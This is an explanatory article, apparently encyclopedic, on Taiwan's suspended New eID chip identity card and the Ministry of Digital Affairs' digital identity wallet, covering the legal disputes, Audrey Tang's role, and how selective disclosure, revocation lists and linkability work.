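# Audrey Tang, Taiwan's halted New eID card and the digital identity wallet

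## The New eID card and why it was halted

The New eID was a chip-based identity card that Taiwan's Ministry of the Interior planned to issue to every citizen to replace the paper card. The cabinet suspended it on 21 January 2021, before the trial issue began. Lawyers, security researchers and civic groups had criticized the plan since 2019, mostly over privacy, security and the lack of a law to support it. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, founded in 2022, later chose a voluntary phone wallet for digital credentials instead. Audrey Tang, that ministry's first head, has argued that such credentials can distinguish people from bots without requiring people to give their names.

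Tang was a programmer before entering government. The host of George Washington University's *《東亞熱點》對談* (2020), a radio interview, introduced Tang as a contributor to the programming languages Perl and Haskell who had advised Apple and sat on a government open-data committee. Tang joined the cabinet in October 2016 as a minister without portfolio (one who runs no ministry), in charge of digital policy, then led the Ministry of Digital Affairs from August 2022 to May 2024. Tang was therefore in the cabinet throughout the New eID affair, but the interior minister was responsible for the card.

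Taiwan's citizens carry a laminated paper card with a photo and a number they keep for life. They need it to vote, and banks and employers routinely ask to see it. In *數位身分識別證說明簡報* (2020), its slides defending the New eID, the Interior Ministry counted eleven items of personal data on the card, including the names of the holder's parents and spouse. Taipei Times (2022) reported that a Taipei court granted one man a card without those names on privacy grounds.

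Since 2003 Taiwan has also offered the Citizen Digital Certificate, an optional card for proving identity and signing documents online. People pay extra for it, and most never got one. The Interior Ministry's plan for the new card, *數位身分識別證（New eID）* (2019), reports that the ministry had issued about 6.48 million certificates by November 2018, in a population of 23.59 million, and that some 4 million were still valid.

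The certificate works by digital signature, a code that a person makes with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Software first condenses the message into a short digest, which the chip combines with the secret key to produce the signature. To check it, the recipient puts the message, the signature and the public key into a formula that comes out true or false. If someone has altered even one character, it comes out false. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret key from the public one, so a valid signature is strong evidence that the signer held the secret key. Identifying the signer also requires a certificate, which is a short statement that a given public key belongs to a given person, signed by an authority (here the Interior Ministry).

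### How the card was to work

The New eID would have combined the paper card and the Citizen Digital Certificate in one polycarbonate card. The front would have shown the holder's name, number, date of birth and photo. The back would have shown marital status (without the spouse's name), two dates, barcodes and a machine-readable strip. By the ministry's count, this would have cut the personal data printed on the card from eleven items to five. Most of the other items would have moved to the chip, which the ministry divided into four zones.

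| Zone | Contents | What a reader needed |
|---|---|---|
| Household area | Registered address, only as far as the neighbourhood | Nothing |
| Public | Name, ID number, date of birth, full address, military service status, marital status, photo | A code taken from the card's serial number or machine-readable strip |
| Encrypted | Names of spouse, father and mother, birthplace, sex | The ministry's permission and the holder's six-digit PIN |
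| Citizen Digital Certificate (optional) | Name and last four digits of the ID number, with the signing function | A separate PIN of 8 to 12 digits |

The code for the public zone came from the card itself, so anyone with the card and a suitable reader could have seen the home address that the ministry had just removed from the card's face. The ministry responded with a draft rule that nobody could insist on reading the chip.

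Online use relied only on the card's certificate zone. In the usual login design, the service sends the card a fresh random number, the holder types the PIN, and the chip signs the number and returns the signature with the certificate. The service checks that signature and the one on the certificate. It also checks that the card is still valid, and the ministry offered a daily list of cancelled cards and an online lookup for this purpose. The secret key never leaves the chip, a point that came up when Tang met household-registration officials in 2017, according to archive.tw's *戶政司及資管處來訪* (2017). A holder who declined the certificate could still show the card at a counter but could not use it to apply for anything online.

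The chip did not contain health-insurance or driving-licence data, though press accounts conflict on this and Taiwan News (2020) reported that the card incorporated both. Neither appears in any of the four zones, and the ministry stated that the chip would hold no biometrics and no other agency's data. The Control Yuan, the branch of government that scrutinises officials, recorded that statement in its March 2021 investigation report (*調查報告*). The confusion is understandable, because the ministry advertised that holders could use the card to log in and look up health records or vehicle registrations.

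The card was part of a wider plan in which T-Road, a government data-exchange network comparable to Estonia's X-Road, would carry records between agencies. *eID與T-Road* (Wu 吳, 2020) describes a companion platform, MyData, that would let citizens agree to send their records to agencies or companies. The ministry gave the example of a newborn, whose parents must deal with separate offices for the birth registration, the health card, the birth subsidy and the vaccinations. It called the card a key and insisted that it was not a database. It expected online applications to save the public almost NT$16 billion a year in travel and time.

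### The objections and the ministry's replies

The Control Yuan noted that the card's opponents were mostly experts in security and law, with far fewer from the general public. Their first objection was that no statute authorized the card. Article 52 of the Household Registration Act lets the ministry set the identity card's "format" and "content", and the ministry argued that this included adding a chip. It also argued that a special law would be redundant because other acts already covered data protection, cybersecurity and electronic signatures. The Information Law Center at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, replied in *數位身分證與身分識別問答集* (2021) that legislators half a century earlier had only paper in mind. The center's director, Chiou Wen-tsong, argued that under the ministry's reading, even a chip under the skin would count as a new format.

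The legislature's legal bureau agreed with the ministry that no new law was needed, because it thought the card merely digitised existing content and added an optional certificate. The Control Yuan disagreed, and its comparison with money is hard to rebut. Credit cards and electronic payments came with their own regulations rather than being treated as cash in a new format.

The critics' second worry was linkability, the possibility of recognising that two uses of a credential came from the same person. Each service that accepted the card would keep its own record of the visit. Anyone who obtained two sets of records could match them, because a certificate presents the same public key everywhere and the lifelong ID number is already in a great many databases. The health card uses that number too, as Tang mentioned in archive.tw's *Conversation with Jun Murai* (2021). The ministry stressed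 that no check ever went back to its own servers, so no single agency could see a holder's whole trail. This seems right as an account of the software, but it does not rule out matching records from different services.

Ho Jan-ming, a computer scientist at Academia Sinica, told the Control Yuan that the databases all existed already. His concern was that no rule prevented the government from linking them, whether or not it would do so. By contrast, Japan restricts the use of its national number to social security, tax and disaster response, and Estonia lets citizens see which official looked at their data, when and why. The ministry's draft ban on compulsory chip reading was a partial step towards such safeguards, but the Information Law Center pointed out that it provided for no supervisor and no penalties.

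Critics also objected that the new card would be compulsory. The ministry planned to void the old cards once everyone had had a chance to switch, which would have left anyone who refused with only a passport or household register as identification. In *有關全面換發晶片身分證（eID）之建議* (2019), the Taiwan Association for Human Rights and Taiwan Democracy Watch asked that citizens be free to keep a paper card. They disputed the ministry's argument about forgery by noting that its own papers credited the paper card with 21 anti-forgery features. The ministry could point to real forgeries, including 856 altered cards that Taipei police seized in a single case in 2016. It responded to the concern about choice by saying that people could leave the certificate off and hand over a printed list of the chip's contents instead of letting anyone read the chip.

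According to Chiou's comparison, Germany and Estonia also oblige citizens to hold a chip card, but under dedicated statutes. The Control Yuan had a more practical doubt. Taiwan had had an electronic identity since 2003, and the ministry blamed the slow growth of online government on the small number of certificates. The Control Yuan thought the slow growth was instead the reason there were so few certificates.

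The card's readers appeared to pose a greater security risk than its chip, which Ho conceded had a more advanced specification than the health card's. Lee (李, 2020), in *國民身分證晶片化後的資安威脅與個資隱憂*, warned that a criminal could fit a skimming device inside a reader or plant a Trojan on the computer behind it, and that no security rules covered readers. The ministry cited a one-time encrypted channel between chip and reader and tests by outside laboratories. But according to its slides, it also left each agency to check its own readers for malicious parts, which seems to acknowledge the risk Lee described.

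The supply chain drew more attention because of China. The chips came from the Dutch firm NXP, which had them made at TSMC in Taiwan. The French firm IDEMIA, which also has a subsidiary in Shenzhen, was to supply half of the 30 million blank cards from a Czech plant. The legal representative of the planning consultancy was a partner in a Shanghai law firm, and a company linked to Chunghwa Telecom, the system builder, had done work for Chinese banks. The ministry replied that the blank cards held no personal data, that the state printing plant would replace their keys on a closed network, and that the Shenzhen factory was not involved. The Control Yuan still could not rule out Chinese influence in three of the six contracts on public record. Its finding concerned business ties, and nobody had shown any tampering.

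The government's systems were probably an easier target. The law required its agencies to have 1,678 dedicated security staff, but they had 993. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights has since described a leak of the same ministry's household-registration data that covered nearly the entire population. The leak did not depend on a chip card, so it is stronger evidence against the ministry's assurances than against the card's design.

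The lack of an independent data-protection authority underlay all of this. Each ministry enforced data-protection rules in its own field, and Chiou asked how an agency that had leaked records could be expected to supervise itself. The Interior Ministry answered that existing law still bound every agency and that the cabinet was studying the matter. This was a fair but limited answer, since the ministry had no power to create such an authority. The lack of one was the objection on which Tang sided with the critics.

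### From cabinet decision to suspension

On 27 December 2018 the cabinet resolved to replace every card, starting in 2020. In June 2019 it approved a budget of NT$4.89 billion (about US$160 million, or about NT$207 per person). Eight days later the ministry signed the card-making contract with the state printing plant, which Brian Hioe of *New Bloom* valued at NT$3.3 billion. The consultants the ministry had hired to design the scheme did not deliver their full plans until that November. Everyone aged 14 and over was to have a card before the local elections of late 2022, and the Control Yuan attributed much of the hurry to that deadline.

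The pandemic then delayed card-making machinery from abroad, as Taipei Times reported, and the ministry abandoned its planned October 2020 launch. It needed five rounds of tendering to find a builder for the computer system. In October the interior minister, Hsu Kuo-yung, promised a small voluntary trial from January 2021 and a national launch in July. By 11 December Premier Su Tseng-chang had said that July was no longer certain. Penghu, New Taipei and Hsinchu were to host the trial, according to Public Television Service's *Third Court Session for Use of eID in Taiwan*, but they pulled out one after another. Hsinchu was the last to withdraw, on 26 December according to the Control Yuan, though Watchout's *唐鳳直播也挺不住!eID 爭議一次看!* says the city asked for a pause the day before.

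Tang spent that December defending the card, but Tang's earlier record is more mixed. At the 2017 meeting with household-registration officials, Tang insisted that records be encrypted so that only the person concerned could read them (SayIt, *戶政司及資管處來訪*, 2017). On 29 July 2020, after an Academia Sinica seminar, Tang backed creating an independent data-protection agency before the card's rollout, Taiwan News reported. Tang told journalists that audits by a body with outside members carry more legitimacy, and hoped to bring a bill to the next session of the legislature. Tang treated the agency as a condition for the card but did not oppose the card itself.

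In mid-December 2020, Tang suggested that people worried about leaks cover two spots on the card with opaque tape. On 21 December, Tang and Hsu held a livestream together to calm the public, which earned them the nickname "eID雙寶", roughly "the eID double act". On 8 January 2021, an interviewer asked whether Tang meant that paper cards were less safe, and Tang replied by pointing to a future special law for the digital card, according to SayIt's *風傳媒來訪* (2021).

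Thirteen days later the cabinet suspended the plan until such a law existed, as Focus Taiwan's *Digital ID card plan suspended* (2021) reported. Su gave the order. Public Television Service attributed the reversal to wide public attention and to doubts among the ruling party's legislators. Neither the broadcaster nor the Control Yuan attributes any role in the decision to Tang.

### The lawsuit and the Control Yuan's verdict

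At least 58 people had sued in August 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Lawyers hail court ruling that Taiwan's digital ID scheme needs special laws*. They asked the Taipei High Administrative Court to stop the ministry from voiding the old cards. The court dismissed the suit on 10 May 2023 because the government had already shelved the plan, as the Judicial Reform Foundation's *Latest Strategic Litigation Report* (2023) explains. Biometric Update wrongly describes the outcome as a ruling against the government.

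The eID suit failed on other grounds, but the judges added that forcing chip cards on people under the Household Registration Act was "clearly contrary to the principle of reservation of laws", in the translation given by the Taiwan Association for Human Rights' *Joint Statement on the Adjudication of the Litigation of eID*. That principle requires the state to have a statute, passed by the legislature, for an intrusion of this size. The remark is probably not binding, because it did not decide the case, but a ministry that tried again without a statute would have to argue against it. The courts also refused to let one plaintiff add a claim to a right to a non-digital card, and the Constitutional Court declined the case in *113年審裁字第306號* (2024).

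The Control Yuan had reached the same view on legal authority in March 2021, when it compared the New eID to two earlier failures. In 1998 it had censured a government commission over a "national card" that combined identity with health insurance and left room for electronic signatures and an electronic purse. It held that "format" meant outward appearance and did not cover new functions. In 2005 the Constitutional Court struck down a rule that made fingerprints a condition of getting an identity card, because mass collection of such data requires a major public purpose, a closely fitted and less intrusive means, and an explicit law. The ministry objected that the New eID contained neither health data nor fingerprints. But the card's first design stored a photo at 600 dots per inch, sharp enough for facial recognition, which the Control Yuan classed with fingerprints.

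By December 2020 the ministry had lowered the photo's resolution, switched off contactless reading and made the certificate optional. The Control Yuan counted seven major changes in all. These were real concessions, but they came after the contracts, and the investigators found no proper evidence or procedure behind them. The ministry had not assessed the card's effect on privacy, so it could not show that the benefits outweighed the harm. It had held at least 116 formal meetings, yet it published the specification for the computer system before its expert reviewers had commented, and one of them quit. The Control Yuan found no clear breach of procurement law. It also cited Tang's remark on the livestream that the printed photo was very hard to forge, and asked why, in that case, the chip should store another.

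The government does not appear to have revived the New eID since, and it is unclear whether anyone has formally ended it. Household offices still issue identity cards the old way. Chen (陳, 2026) reported in *新北三區里界調整上路 10萬張身分證免費換發免奔波* that New Taipei began replacing about 104,000 of them in July 2026 after redrawing neighbourhood boundaries. The Citizen Digital Certificate, which the New eID was to absorb, is still widely used. By April 2025 people could use it for 1,088 public and private services, and they used it 344 million times in 2024. Lin (林, 2026) reported in *審計部：行動自然人憑證乏人問津 使用僅佔總次數1.16%* that only 1.16% of those uses went through its phone version.

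## How the wallet issues, stores and shows credentials

The Taiwan Digital Identity Wallet is a free phone app that stores digital versions of documents such as diplomas and licences, and lets users show chosen parts of them. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) began researching it in 2023, two years after the cabinet suspended the New eID. That January the ministry joined the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, and the FIDO Alliance, which writes standards for logging in without passwords. The ministry told the legislature in April 2026 that membership gave it access to draft standards.

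The first prototype turned the phone version of the Citizen Digital Certificate into a verifiable credential and placed it in an existing blockchain wallet, as Huang Yen-lin, who led the early work at MODA, describes in *113-116數位創新關鍵基礎建設計畫*. A verifiable credential is a set of statements about a person that an issuer signs digitally so that others can check it. According to *Proof of Concept* (2024), a developer's account, the prototype also used Semaphore, a tool for proving that someone belongs to a group without revealing which member they are. The ministry left that feature out of the app it launched in 2025.

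On 5 January 2024 the cabinet approved a programme for 2024 to 2027 with a budget of NT$780 million. MODA completed a draft design a week later and version 1.0.0 in March. Tang oversaw the research and design but left that May, before the launch. Under the next minister, Yennun Huang, MODA showed a prototype on 10 March 2025. On 31 March it opened a sandbox, a test site where organisations can practise issuing and checking credentials (MODA, 2025). Lin Yi-jing was minister by 17 December, when MODA introduced the app with six pilot uses. A budget cut in 2025 had led MODA to scale back the programme's other projects and extend the programme to 2028. The total budget stayed at NT$780 million, including about NT$589 million for the wallet, according to MODA's revised programme plan (2025).

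### Why the ministry says it is not an identity card

MODA's *What is the Taiwan Digital Identity Wallet (TW DIW)?* describes the app as "neither an e-wallet nor a digital ID card". TVBS reported that the project was originally called "Digital Wallet", but MODA renamed it because people took it for a payment tool.

The wallet creates no credentials of its own, unlike the New eID, which was itself a credential. A university still issues the diploma and a licensing office still issues the driving licence, and the app only carries digital versions of them. MODA's draft *Taiwan Digital Identity Decentralized Identity Public Service for Authentication and Authorization* (January 2024) ruled out both a "centralized digital national identity" and any new identities.

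The difference is real but narrower than the slogan suggests. The same draft proposed building citizens' "de facto identity" from documents that public and private bodies already issue. In *Promoting the Taiwan Digital Identity Wallet*, MODA expected people to store Citizen Digital Certificates, health insurance cards and driving licences in the wallet. A driving licence on a phone identifies its owner about as well as a plastic one. The wallet differs from the New eID mainly because it is voluntary, has many issuers and lets the owner hide part of a document.

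### From the issuer to the phone

Denken Chen, an app developer and technical adviser to the project, gave the fullest technical description of the wallet in a talk to a W3C group in May 2025. Chen was giving a personal account, and the machine-made transcript in W3C's *CCG Weekly 2025-05-13* (2025) garbles many terms. Chen's slides from that September, posted as denkeni (2025), *TWIGF 2025:台灣數位憑證皮夾的國際標準協定採用與國際介接現實*, list the standards from the talk clearly. The ministry's revised plan independently confirms two of them, decentralized identifiers and the W3C format for verifiable credentials, but Chen is the main source for the others.

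The issuer signs the credential, the holder keeps it on a phone, and the verifier, such as an employer or a shop, checks it.

The phone first makes a pair of keys in its secure hardware. The secret key stays there, as it would have stayed in the New eID's chip. Chen said the project uses a common type of key called P-256 because phones' secure hardware supported no other. The 2024 draft had already specified that secret keys and biometric data would stay on users' devices and off government servers. The holder unlocks the key with a fingerprint or face scan, which the phone checks by itself.

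The public key then serves as the holder's address. The wallet follows the standard for decentralized identifiers, which a person or organisation can create without applying to a central registry. It uses the simplest kind, did:key, in which the identifier is just the public key written in a standard form, so anyone who receives the identifier has the key without looking it up. There is no public list of holders, and a verifier learns a holder's identifier only when the holder shows it a credential. The app can also contain several separate wallets, each with its own key.

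The drawback is that anyone who changes phones needs a new key, a new identifier and fresh copies of every credential. The 2024 draft included a promise that people could quickly re-establish their identity after a theft. In May 2025 Chen said the search had not yet turned up a good enough way to let holders change keys, and pointed out that people replace phones far more often than cards. That November the app still used only did:key, according to *Digital Identity Wallet Project in Taiwan* (2025), W3C's notes of a second talk by Chen.

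The phone fetches a credential using OpenID4VCI, a set of rules for how a wallet requests a credential and how an issuer delivers it. The National Taiwan University of Science and Technology's *User Guide for the Digital Credential Wallet* (2026) describes how a graduate adds a diploma. The graduate uploads a PDF of the diploma to a website, enters a code sent by email, and scans the QR code that the site produces. The diploma then appears in the app.

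During that exchange, the phone sends the issuer its public key and signs a fresh random number to prove that it has the matching secret key. The issuer writes the public key into the credential before signing it. This technique, called device binding, prevents a thief from using a copy of the credential on another phone, because the secret key is still in the first phone's hardware.

A valid signature does not show how carefully the issuer checked the person's identity. Chen's team therefore added an optional field in which issuers can declare a level of assurance, with the highest level for checks made in person. A bank could choose to accept only credentials at that level. Nobody audited these declarations in May 2025, so the bank would have had to trust the issuer.

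### Showing two fields out of four

Selective disclosure means showing chosen fields of a credential while the others stay hidden. The wallet does this with SD-JWT, a format in which the issuer signs coded versions of the fields and the holder later decides which codes to explain. An invented driving licence with four fields shows how it works. (Taiwan had no digital driving licence when Chen spoke in May 2025.)

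The issuer generates a separate random value for each field, joins it to the field's name and content, and condenses the result into a short code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate the text from the hash. The issuer lists the four hashes in shuffled order, adds the phone's public key, and signs the hashes and key together. It then sends the signed list to the phone with the four fields and their random values.

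The holder then wants to rent a car. The rental desk needs to know the holder's name and which vehicles they may drive. The random values and hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Field | Content | Random value | Hash on the signed list | What the desk receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Wang Mei-ling | q7F… | Xa4… | Content, random value and hash |
| Licence class | Small car | 2mK… | 9Tb… | Content, random value and hash |
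| Date of birth | 14 March 1991 | Zc8… | hR1… | Hash only |
| Address | 8 Park Road, Tainan | v3N… | L6e… | Hash only |

The desk displays a QR code, which leads the phone to a request for two named fields. This exchange follows OpenID4VP, the counterpart of OpenID4VCI for showing credentials. The holder scans the code, sees the request, selects the fields and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. The phone sends the signed list and the two chosen fields with their random values. It also signs a fresh number from the desk, so nobody can record the reply and reuse it.

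The desk's software checks the issuer's signature on the list and the phone's signature on the fresh number. It then hashes the name with its random value and looks for the result, Xa4…, on the list. If the hash is there, the name is exactly what the issuer signed. The software does the same for the licence class. It also detects two more hashes on the list but cannot decode them.

The random values matter because many personal details have few possible answers. A century contains only about 36,500 dates, so if the issuer hashed the date of birth alone, a dishonest rental desk could hash every date on a laptop in well under a second and see which one matched. A typical random value has 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Testing even one date with all of them would take about 10 billion billion years at a trillion guesses a second. Each field also needs its own random value.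 If the fields shared one, a holder who showed their name would also reveal the random value, and the desk could go back to guessing the birth date.

SD-JWT lets the holder show or hide a field, but it cannot calculate anything from that field. A hash of the birth date 14 March 1991 cannot prove that the holder is over 18, so the holder would have to reveal the date. To avoid that, the issuer must sign a separate field such as "over 18: yes", and another for each other age limit that verifiers might check. Someone who is 17 when the licence is issued needs an updated credential after turning 18.

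MODA's publicity is misleading about selective disclosure. *What Is the Taiwan Digital Identity Wallet?* suggests that a person prove they are over 18 by disclosing only their birth date, which tells the verifier much more than it needs. It also says that the wallet's selective disclosure uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The revised plan lists those proofs as a future addition, and Chen's slides describe them as a possible replacement for SD-JWT. Chen said the government preferred SD-JWT because it was more mature, easier to build, and easier to explain to citizens, lawyers and other ministries.

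Choosing which fields to show also gives holders less control than it may seem. If the rental desk insists on an address, a customer who hides it probably won't be able to rent a car. One remedy is to make verifiers declare in advance which fields they need, so that somebody can object to excessive requests. Chen said in November 2025 that the project had not done this yet. The app does record what the holder has shown and to whom, which helps people who later want a company to delete their data.

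Customers in Taiwan's convenience stores are used to showing a QR code for the clerk to scan, but the wallet's basic method has the customer scan the verifier's code. Letting the clerk scan the customer's code requires a server between the phone and the till, because the wallet has no online component. In May 2025, Chen's team had not settled on a design. The team was also working on contactless reading, which is difficult because the customer has to hold the phone against a reader while picking fields on the phone's screen.

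### Checking for cancelled credentials

A signature remains valid even after the licensing office has withdrawn the licence, so the desk must also check whether the credential has been cancelled. The wallet uses a W3C standard called Bitstring Status List for this check. The issuer publishes a long row of zeros and ones, and each credential includes its own position in the row. A one at that position means the issuer has cancelled the credential.

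The desk downloads the whole row and looks up the position itself. The standard requires at least 131,072 positions, so the issuer cannot tell from the download which customer is at the desk. The download is small because long runs of zeros compress well. MODA advertises that credentials can be verified offline. A verifier can check the signatures without a connection, but it cannot learn of cancellations made since its last download.

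Issuers are also concerned about the cost of the status list, which they have to provide for free, according to the patchy notes of Chen's November talk.

### The registers of issuers and verifiers

Anyone can make a key pair and sign a driving licence with it, so the rental desk needs a trustworthy way to check which public key belongs to the licensing office. The ministry plans a "trust list" of approved issuers and verifiers, with each organisation's decentralized identifier and public key. It intends to anchor the list on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and that nobody can alter unnoticed.

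Chen argued for the blockchain mainly because it would stay available if the government's servers failed. A verifier could still get the issuers' keys from the ledger without permission, whereas keeping a government website running almost without interruption is difficult and expensive. The list would contain no personal data. This is an improvement on the 2024 draft, which allowed people's credentials to be stored on public blockchains in a privacy-protected form, though it is very hard to erase anything from such ledgers.

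The ministry's revised plan seems to overstate the change when it claims that this design moves trust from a single central institution to a decentralized network. The network can protect the list from tampering and keep it available, but the ministry still decides who gets on it. Will Abramson, who chaired the May 2025 meeting, pressed Chen on this, and Chen confirmed that MODA would collect the keys, starting with those of government issuers. At the November meeting, a participant asked whether the ministry could instead sign the list and let many parties distribute copies. That would also reveal tampering and survive a server failure. The blockchain would add a public history of changes, which could expose the ministry if it showed different lists to different people.

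The verifiers' part of the list protects holders from fraudsters, who could otherwise put up a QR code, pose as a car-rental company and collect personal data. In the design Chen described, the app marks listed verifiers with a green tick and shows a warning for all others, but the holder can ignore the warning and send the data anyway. Holders can therefore still be scammed, but Chen defended the choice on the principle that people should control their own credentials.

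It is unclear whether the ministry will keep letting anyone issue and check credentials freely. It still promised this in September 2024, in Ting's *Digital Wallet Project in Taiwan* (2024). Under the revised plan, however, the trust list defines which organisations may ask holders to show a credential. This could mean that the wallet warns holders about requests from unlisted organisations or blocks those requests outright.

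The ministry also had not settled who should run the register. By November 2025 it required organisations to register with their government-issued electronic certificate. Chen thought this was too cumbersome for large organisations and would have preferred to let them prove control of their web address. Chen also argued that independent bodies should be able to keep their own lists of verifiers, which people could load into any wallet, much as computer owners can choose which certificate authorities to trust.

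### The release of the source code

The ministry has promised since the 2024 draft to publish the wallet's source code. Ting extended the promise to the kits for issuers and verifiers, and said anyone in the world could use and adapt them without asking permission. In March 2025 the ministry said it would release the code gradually, and in May Chen said this would happen from August to November. On 11 November Chen said the work was still in progress. The revised plan, which the cabinet approved three days later, again commits the ministry to releasing the code.

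Publishing the code matters more for this app than for most, because holders otherwise have to trust the ministry's claim that their data stays on the phone. Outside experts could use the code to check that claim and the use of each standard, if they could also confirm that the app in the stores matches the published code. Developers could also use it to build competing wallets, as Chen hoped to do. In May 2025 Chen thought this was technically possible, but said the question of whether to regulate such wallets had not yet come up.

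## What the wallet leaves exposed, its legal footing and its use so far

The wallet keeps credentials on the holder's phone, but every organisation that checks one receives data it can store. If two organisations compare records, they can often tell that they dealt with the same person, even if that person hid their name from one of them.

### How two verifiers can recognise the same person

Suppose Wang Mei-ling, the holder of the invented licence, shows her name and licence class to the car-rental desk. A week later she shows the same licence to a go-kart track, which asks only for the licence class. The track does not learn her name, but it receives the issuer's signature, her phone's public key and all four hashes, including the one for the name she hid. The rental desk already has identical copies. Any one of these strings is enough to match the two visits, so the desk can tell the track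 who she is. A thief who steals both databases can also link her name to the track visit. The random values that stop anyone guessing her birth date also make each hash unique to her licence, which makes matching easier.

In *Digital Identity to ZKP*, Chen (2025) decoded a sample driving licence from the wallet's own issuing service. The holder could hide six fields, but the holder's identifier and public key stayed visible. So did the time the licence became valid, 3:56:01 pm on 7 October 2025, Taiwan time, which few other licences would share to the second. The verifier also needs the credential's position on the cancellation list, which is unique to that credential.

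The weakness comes from ordinary digital signatures and is not specific to Taiwan. In *Innovation Highlights of EUDI Funke*, the cryptographer Anja Lehmann calls these signatures great for security but bad for privacy, because each one works as a unique identifier.

Critics had made much the same complaint about the New eID. The wallet is somewhat better, since a holder can often keep the lifelong ID number hidden. But a diploma and a driving licence in the same wallet show the same key, so an employer and a rental desk could match the two documents. To avoid this, holders would have to plan ahead and keep documents in separate wallets within the app, which few are likely to do.

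### One-time copies and zero-knowledge proofs

One remedy is for the issuer to sign a batch of copies, say fifty, and for the phone to use each copy only once. Every copy needs new random values, a new phone key and its own position on the cancellation list, and the issuer must round off the start time. The rental desk and the go-kart track would then have no matching strings, unless Wang Mei-ling showed both of them her name. This method requires managing more keys, keeping a longer cancellation list and regularly getting new copies from the issuer.

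One-time copies do not protect the holder from the issuer. The licensing office made all fifty and can record whose they are, so it could identify her if the track sent it a copy.

A zero-knowledge proof would close that gap too. The phone keeps the whole credential to itself and sends only a proof that the credential passes certain checks. Chen explains this with Longfellow, a system whose code Google published in July 2025. To show that someone is over 18, the phone proves five things together:

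1. The issuer's signature on the credential is valid.
2. The credential contains a particular phone's public key.
3. That phone has signed the current request.
4. The "over 18" field says yes.
5. The credential has not expired.

The verifier learns which issuer signed and that all five checks succeeded, but never receives the signature or the phone's key. The phone makes a new, randomised proof each time, so two verifiers cannot match their proofs, and the issuer cannot recognise a proof either.

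The five checks do not test whether the licence has been cancelled. If the verifier had to look up the licence's position on the wallet's cancellation list, that position would again identify the holder. To prevent this, the phone would have to prove that the licence was still valid without revealing the position, or issuers would have to sign credentials that expire within days. A proof also cannot stop a verifier from insisting on a name or hide the phone's network address.

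Selective disclosure was easier to build and explain, and also easier to agree on within the government. Chen said the team had set aside BBS, a type of signature designed for zero-knowledge proofs, partly because every issuer would have had to change how it signs. MODA has no authority over the ministries that issue licences and health cards, so it would have had to persuade them one by one. BBS was also not yet a finished W3C standard. Chen gave a commercial reason too, saying that some industries, such as advertising, earn money from tracking people, and the government wanted a system that would work for most organisations.

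Systems like Longfellow avoid the problem with the ministries because they work on signatures that issuers already produce. The phone does the extra work, and only the wallet app and the verifiers need new software. Chen had talked to developers who were building proofs directly on the wallet's credential format, and expected the government could add these proofs once the wallet was established.

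The wallet does not seem to use zero-knowledge proofs yet. MODA's March 2024 design already suggested them, and the revised programme plan schedules them for 2026 as part of the wallet's privacy upgrade. But the ministry's May 2026 slides still list selective disclosure as the way to limit what people reveal, and do not mention the proofs.

Europe has also been slow to adopt zero-knowledge proofs. Bormann and Lehmann's survey *SoK* (2026) found that current proposals for identity wallets still use classic signatures. Biometric Update's *Complexity, lack of standards holding back confidence in zero knowledge proofs* describes research predicting that the proofs would not be ready for the European wallet's launch in 2026. Lehmann says that practical versions have existed since 2001, but that the European project did not use them because they could not tie a credential to one device. European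 law does set a standard that Taiwan's wallet lacks. It requires the European wallet's framework to support unlinkable use wherever a service doesn't need to identify the person, and it forbids issuers to obtain data for tracking people without their consent.

### Picking up a parcel

Millions of online purchases in Taiwan go to convenience stores, where the clerk checks the customer's identity card or health card before handing over the parcel. The wallet's first everyday use was to replace that check. *No need to bring out ID when picking up goods from supermarkets* (Shengti, 2025) explains how the replacement works at FamilyMart for parcels the customer has already paid for.

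The customer first adds a phone-number credential from one of three telecom companies. The phone must be off Wi-Fi for this step so that the company can confirm the number over its own network. At the store, the customer selects parcel pickup in the app, unlocks it and taps a button to generate a QR code. The clerk scans the code, sees the details needed to identify the customer, such as a name and part of an identification number, and hands over the parcel.

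A clerk's scanner cannot give the phone an address to send the data to, so this method needs a server between the phone and the till. Chen's team had not yet settled on one in May 2025. The natural design is for the phone to upload the chosen fields and display a code that the till uses to retrieve them from the server.

Neither MODA's launch announcement nor Shengti's guide explains who runs such a server or what it keeps. If the phone encrypts the fields so that only the store can read them, the server's operator cannot see the customer's name, but can still see when a phone produced a code and which chain collected the data. Without that encryption, the operator can read the name as well. Either way, the operator could build a log of pickups across more than 11,000 stores. The Interior Ministry could at least say that no check of a New eID went back to its own servers. MODA should publish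 the equivalent facts about parcel pickup, because most people will use that part of the wallet first.

The ministry's slides present parcel pickup as the model case of sharing only what is necessary. The clerk does see less, since customers no longer show a card with their birth date and parents' names. However, the clerk used to glance at the card and give it back, whereas a scan gives the store's computer a copy of the shared data that it can keep. At 7-Eleven, customers also need a membership account with the same phone number, so the chain knows who they are whatever they hide in the wallet.

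### Excessive requests, lost phones and people without one

The planned trust list would determine which organisations may ask for credentials, but it could not stop an approved company from asking for too much. Someone would have to judge the requests, and Chen doubted that any ministry could oversee every situation in which people show a credential. Chen also wanted each verifier to list a contact so that holders could ask to see or delete their data. The pilot has a telephone line and an email address for reporting problems, but Nationality for All's *Taiwan* (2026), a country profile by a group that works on statelessness, found no information about a formal complaints procedure.

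A stolen phone is a smaller danger, because the thief also needs the owner's fingerprint, face or passcode. In its guide, the National Taiwan University of Science and Technology tells graduates to report the loss and lock their credentials at once. They then have to load the credentials again, as they would after any change of phone.

The university sends the verification code in the same email as the PDF diploma, and a person needs only those two items to load the diploma into a wallet. Anyone who breaks into a graduate's mailbox can therefore put the diploma on their own phone, with a valid signature. The diploma would still show the graduate's name, so an employer should notice the mismatch if they check a second document, but might not if they rely on the wallet alone.

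People without a smartphone can keep using physical documents, and for now they lose only some convenience. They would lose more if shops or agencies came to expect the app and treated paper as a nuisance. According to Nationality for All, it was unclear in February 2026 whether foreign residents, refugees and stateless people would be able to use the wallet.

### A trial that began before the rules

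The wallet has no statute of its own, and no Taiwanese law defines "digital identity". Nationality for All names the Electronic Signatures Act and guidelines for financial companies as the nearest rules. Since 2024 the act has given digital signatures the same status as physical ones, but its definition of a digital signature requires a certificate from a certification authority. A wallet holder's key has no such certificate, because the phone makes the key itself.

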